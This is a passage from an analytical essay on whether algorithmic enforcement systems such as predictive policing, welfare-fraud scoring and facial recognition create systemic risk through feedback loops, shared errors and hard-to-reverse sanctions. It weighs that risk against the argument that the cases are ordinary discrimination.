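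The objection they take most seriously is that monoculture explores too little. They compare one group of decision-makers who share all their results with several groups who keep separate records. In both cases, everyone always picks whatever looks best so far. In the long run, the shared system is more likely to misjudge which of two options is better, because bad luck discourages everyone rather than just one group. If ten inspectorates each kept their own files, a few unlucky early inspections would mislead some of them, and the rest would discover the error, provided that somebody eventually compared the files. A shared system can avoid this by exploring deliberately or by combining many models' judgements into one.

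### When the data are local

The experiments on shared errors involve models trained on the same or similar data. Each PredPol-style program learns mostly from one city's records, so cities with the same software needn't make the same errors. Even in the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, models trained on different people's records from the same survey tended to share fewer failures, and the police records of two cities differ much more than those survey records did.

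Where cities do make the same errors, the cause may be similar policing histories rather than a shared supplier.

The correlation premise is therefore strongest for a national benefits model, a large platform or a group of agencies that build their tools on the same language model. It is weakest for local crime maps, even though they dominate the research on feedback loops.

### What outsiders can see

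An algorithm can be easier to check for discrimination than the people it replaces. In a working paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that, with the right safeguards, algorithms make discrimination far easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan add that one shared algorithm is easier to examine than many different ones. Lighthouse Reports could change every Rotterdam claimant's command of Dutch in the data and run the model again, but nobody could repeat a case this way with a caseworker, who would remember the file.

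*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) contrasts a study of a health-care algorithm with an older one in which employers received similar résumés under names such as Jamal and Brendan. The older study found bias on average but couldn't show that any particular firm was at fault.

But rerunning a model shows only how it treats different people. Finding drift requires information about true offending that the enforcer's records don't contain. Behavioral Scientist's *How Algorithms Can Fight Bias Instead of Entrench It* describes this problem in models that predict reoffending. If Black people who reoffend are more likely to be convicted than white people who do, the model will assign Black people a higher probability of reoffending, and later convictions will seem to confirm its predictions. The article adds that such a bias may go unnoticed until circumstances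 change drastically.

Lack of access is the other obstacle, as with Rotterdam's fraud labels and PredPol's patrol logs. The visibility premise therefore holds for biased records, but it overstates how hard biased treatment is to detect when outsiders can obtain the model.

### Deleting the model and keeping the records

Mullainathan argues that software is easier to correct than people. In the health-care case, the algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were less ill. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix the bias. According to the reprint in Deccan Herald, the researchers also offered health systems free help to build an unbiased version, and many accepted. By contrast, training to reduce people's unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

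American policing gives some support to the comparison. *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that police stops of Black civilians in Oakland fell by 43 per cent after new policies and training. People can change, then, but in Oakland it took outside supervision that lasted more than two decades. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that the federal monitor of the New York police department's stop-and-frisk policies still finds problems with officers' conduct.

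Authorities can also drop a model, as Los Angeles and Rotterdam did. Chicago ended its Strategic Subject List in 2019, after giving more than 280,000 residents scores high enough to attract police attention. Withdrawal was slower in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office began using an algorithm in 2011 to identify likely offenders, including children. Deputies visited them and their families repeatedly, often at night. R Street Institute reports that the office ended the program permanently only in 2024, when it settled a civil-rights case, paid four residents $105,000 and admitted violating their constitutional rights.

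The health-care example is easier than most enforcement cases in one important respect, because the researchers could compare the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of how ill people were. An agency that has never made random checks has no such measure, so it may not know what a corrected model should predict.

An enforcement system's records remain after the software is withdrawn. If a police force trains each year's model on the previous five years of data, then one year after it drops a biased system, four-fifths of the training data still come from the time when that system was in use. Even a force that goes back to paper maps may draw them from the same records. It is unclear how much this happens, because accounts of the withdrawals rarely cover what happened to the records.

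Sanctions are harder still to undo. Chicago's inspector general criticised the list for attaching consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction, and deleting a score doesn't erase an arrest. A parent who lost a home while repaying benefits doesn't get it back when the agency retires its model. Mullainathan is probably right about the code, but the reversal premise concerns the effects the code has already had.

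### What learning adds to human enforcement

Feedback can occur without machine learning. In Harcourt's example, police created a ratchet by following a simple arithmetic rule. In the Baltimore simulation, assigning officers from a basic map of the past month's crimes spread them less evenly than PredPol did. The R Street Institute finds it difficult to say what the algorithms add beyond "a well-drawn pin map". In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan says each discovery of a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about the human decisions already being made.

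People can also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin conditions, and the dermatologists were more likely than the models to be all right or all wrong about the same image. However, the models agreed more with one another on darker skin, while the doctors' agreement didn't depend on skin tone. Human bias can also be unevenly spread. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. A victim of that kind of bias has a reasonable chance of fairer treatment elsewhere, but would lose that chance if everyone used the same model.

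Learned systems differ most clearly from human enforcement in scale. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the cases they handle, while Rotterdam's model ranked about 30,000 people by the same rule. A program can also redirect every patrol in a city overnight, much faster than a police academy can change officers' habits. But fast updating can correct errors as well as spread them, and the loop in Jabri's study probably corrected itself.

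A computer's recommendation can also look more neutral than an officer's hunch. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI creates the justification for a police action. In one example from September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI pulled over a woman on a road trip across several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as "suspicious". An officer who stopped her on instinct would have had to explain what looked wrong. This apparent neutrality could make feedback worse if supervisors question flagged stops less than others, but the evidence so far consists of individual cases and legal argument.

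It can become harder to tell who is responsible as more organisations take part. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. Facial recognition software had identified her as the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The manufacturer said police must always corroborate a match independently, and the West Fargo police said they had relied on AI tools used by a "partner agency". Facial recognition isn't a feedback loop, and bureaucracies shifted blame long before computers. But a loop is hard to stop if the supplier, the analyst and the officer each believe somebody else is checking the result.

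### Ordinary discrimination by another name

Many of these cases look like discrimination or poor administration, which already have names, laws and remedies. If the police had investigated before arresting Lipps, they could have discovered that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The IRS counts people who don't answer its letters as noncompliant, and it could stop doing so without any theory of feedback. The R Street Institute contrasts Pasco County with programs that warn high-risk people and also offer them help. Many of these programs have reduced violence. They start from similar data about who is at risk, but differ from Pasco County in openness, due process and whether the visitors offer anything besides pressure.

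On this view, calling the drift a systemic risk does harm. It could direct money towards AI oversight bodies when an agency needs trained examiners, clearer letters and supervisors who read the files. It could also give managers an excuse. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, discusses a hiring algorithm at Amazon that learned from the company's past decisions. Logg compares blaming such an algorithm to blaming a mirror for a bruise, and warns that blaming the algorithm lets the people who made those decisions avoid accountability. The comparison leaves out feedback, since an enforcement model affects later records, but the warning about accountability still applies.

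This rival view is convincing for most of the documented cases, in which one agency chose the target, the data and the penalties, and could have changed them. The view's weakness is that it deals with one organisation at a time. Ten agencies could each pass a discrimination audit while all investigating the same blameless person, and none would see the total number of investigations. The findings of Toups and colleagues suggest that improving each system separately may do little for people whom every system fails.

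The label "systemic risk" is useful when it points to a remedy that no agency can carry out alone. For example, a government could keep a register of which agencies rely on which models, require suppliers to tell all their customers when one of them finds a fault, or count how often different agencies check the same people. If the remedy is for one city to stop using language as a proxy for origin, "discrimination" is the more accurate term and already has legal force.

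### Could it destabilise a society?

Bohdal and colleagues go much further than the argument so far. They imagine biased systems in hiring, lending, health care and criminal justice that all disadvantage the same group. Worse health leads to worse jobs, longer sentences lead to more reoffending, and each result enters the next model's training data. The group eventually protests, but understaffed institutions can't give up the systems, and some protesters turn to violence. Combined with other pressures such as climate change, the conflict could lead to widespread unrest and even civil war. Bohdal and colleagues cite Syria, where a severe drought is thought to have contributed to the 2011 uprising.

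This scenario needs stronger versions of nearly all the premises. The systems would have to be used across most of public life, and their bias would have to keep compounding for years instead of levelling off. The errors would also have to fall on the same group in every sector, and sharing a supplier within one sector would not produce that. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest a different pattern, because shared data had much more effect on which individuals the models failed than on which racial groups they failed. Affected individuals scattered across a population are less likely to organise a revolt than residents of a neighbourhood that feels unfairly targeted.

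The scenario also conflicts with the idea that drift is hard to see. People can resent their treatment without knowing that a model is involved, but to protest against biased AI they must have noticed it. Institutions can then respond, as Pasco County did after residents sued. Bohdal and colleagues answer that removing the model may be too costly by then. That is plausible for a tax office that has lost its examiners, but less so for the police departments that cancelled PredPol.

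Historical examples such as the French Revolution and the Arab Spring show that inequality and exclusion can help to bring down governments. None of them involved learned enforcement, so they can't show how much it would add to that risk. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a closer comparison, but it led to a government's resignation rather than its overthrow, and the risk model's part in that is unclear.
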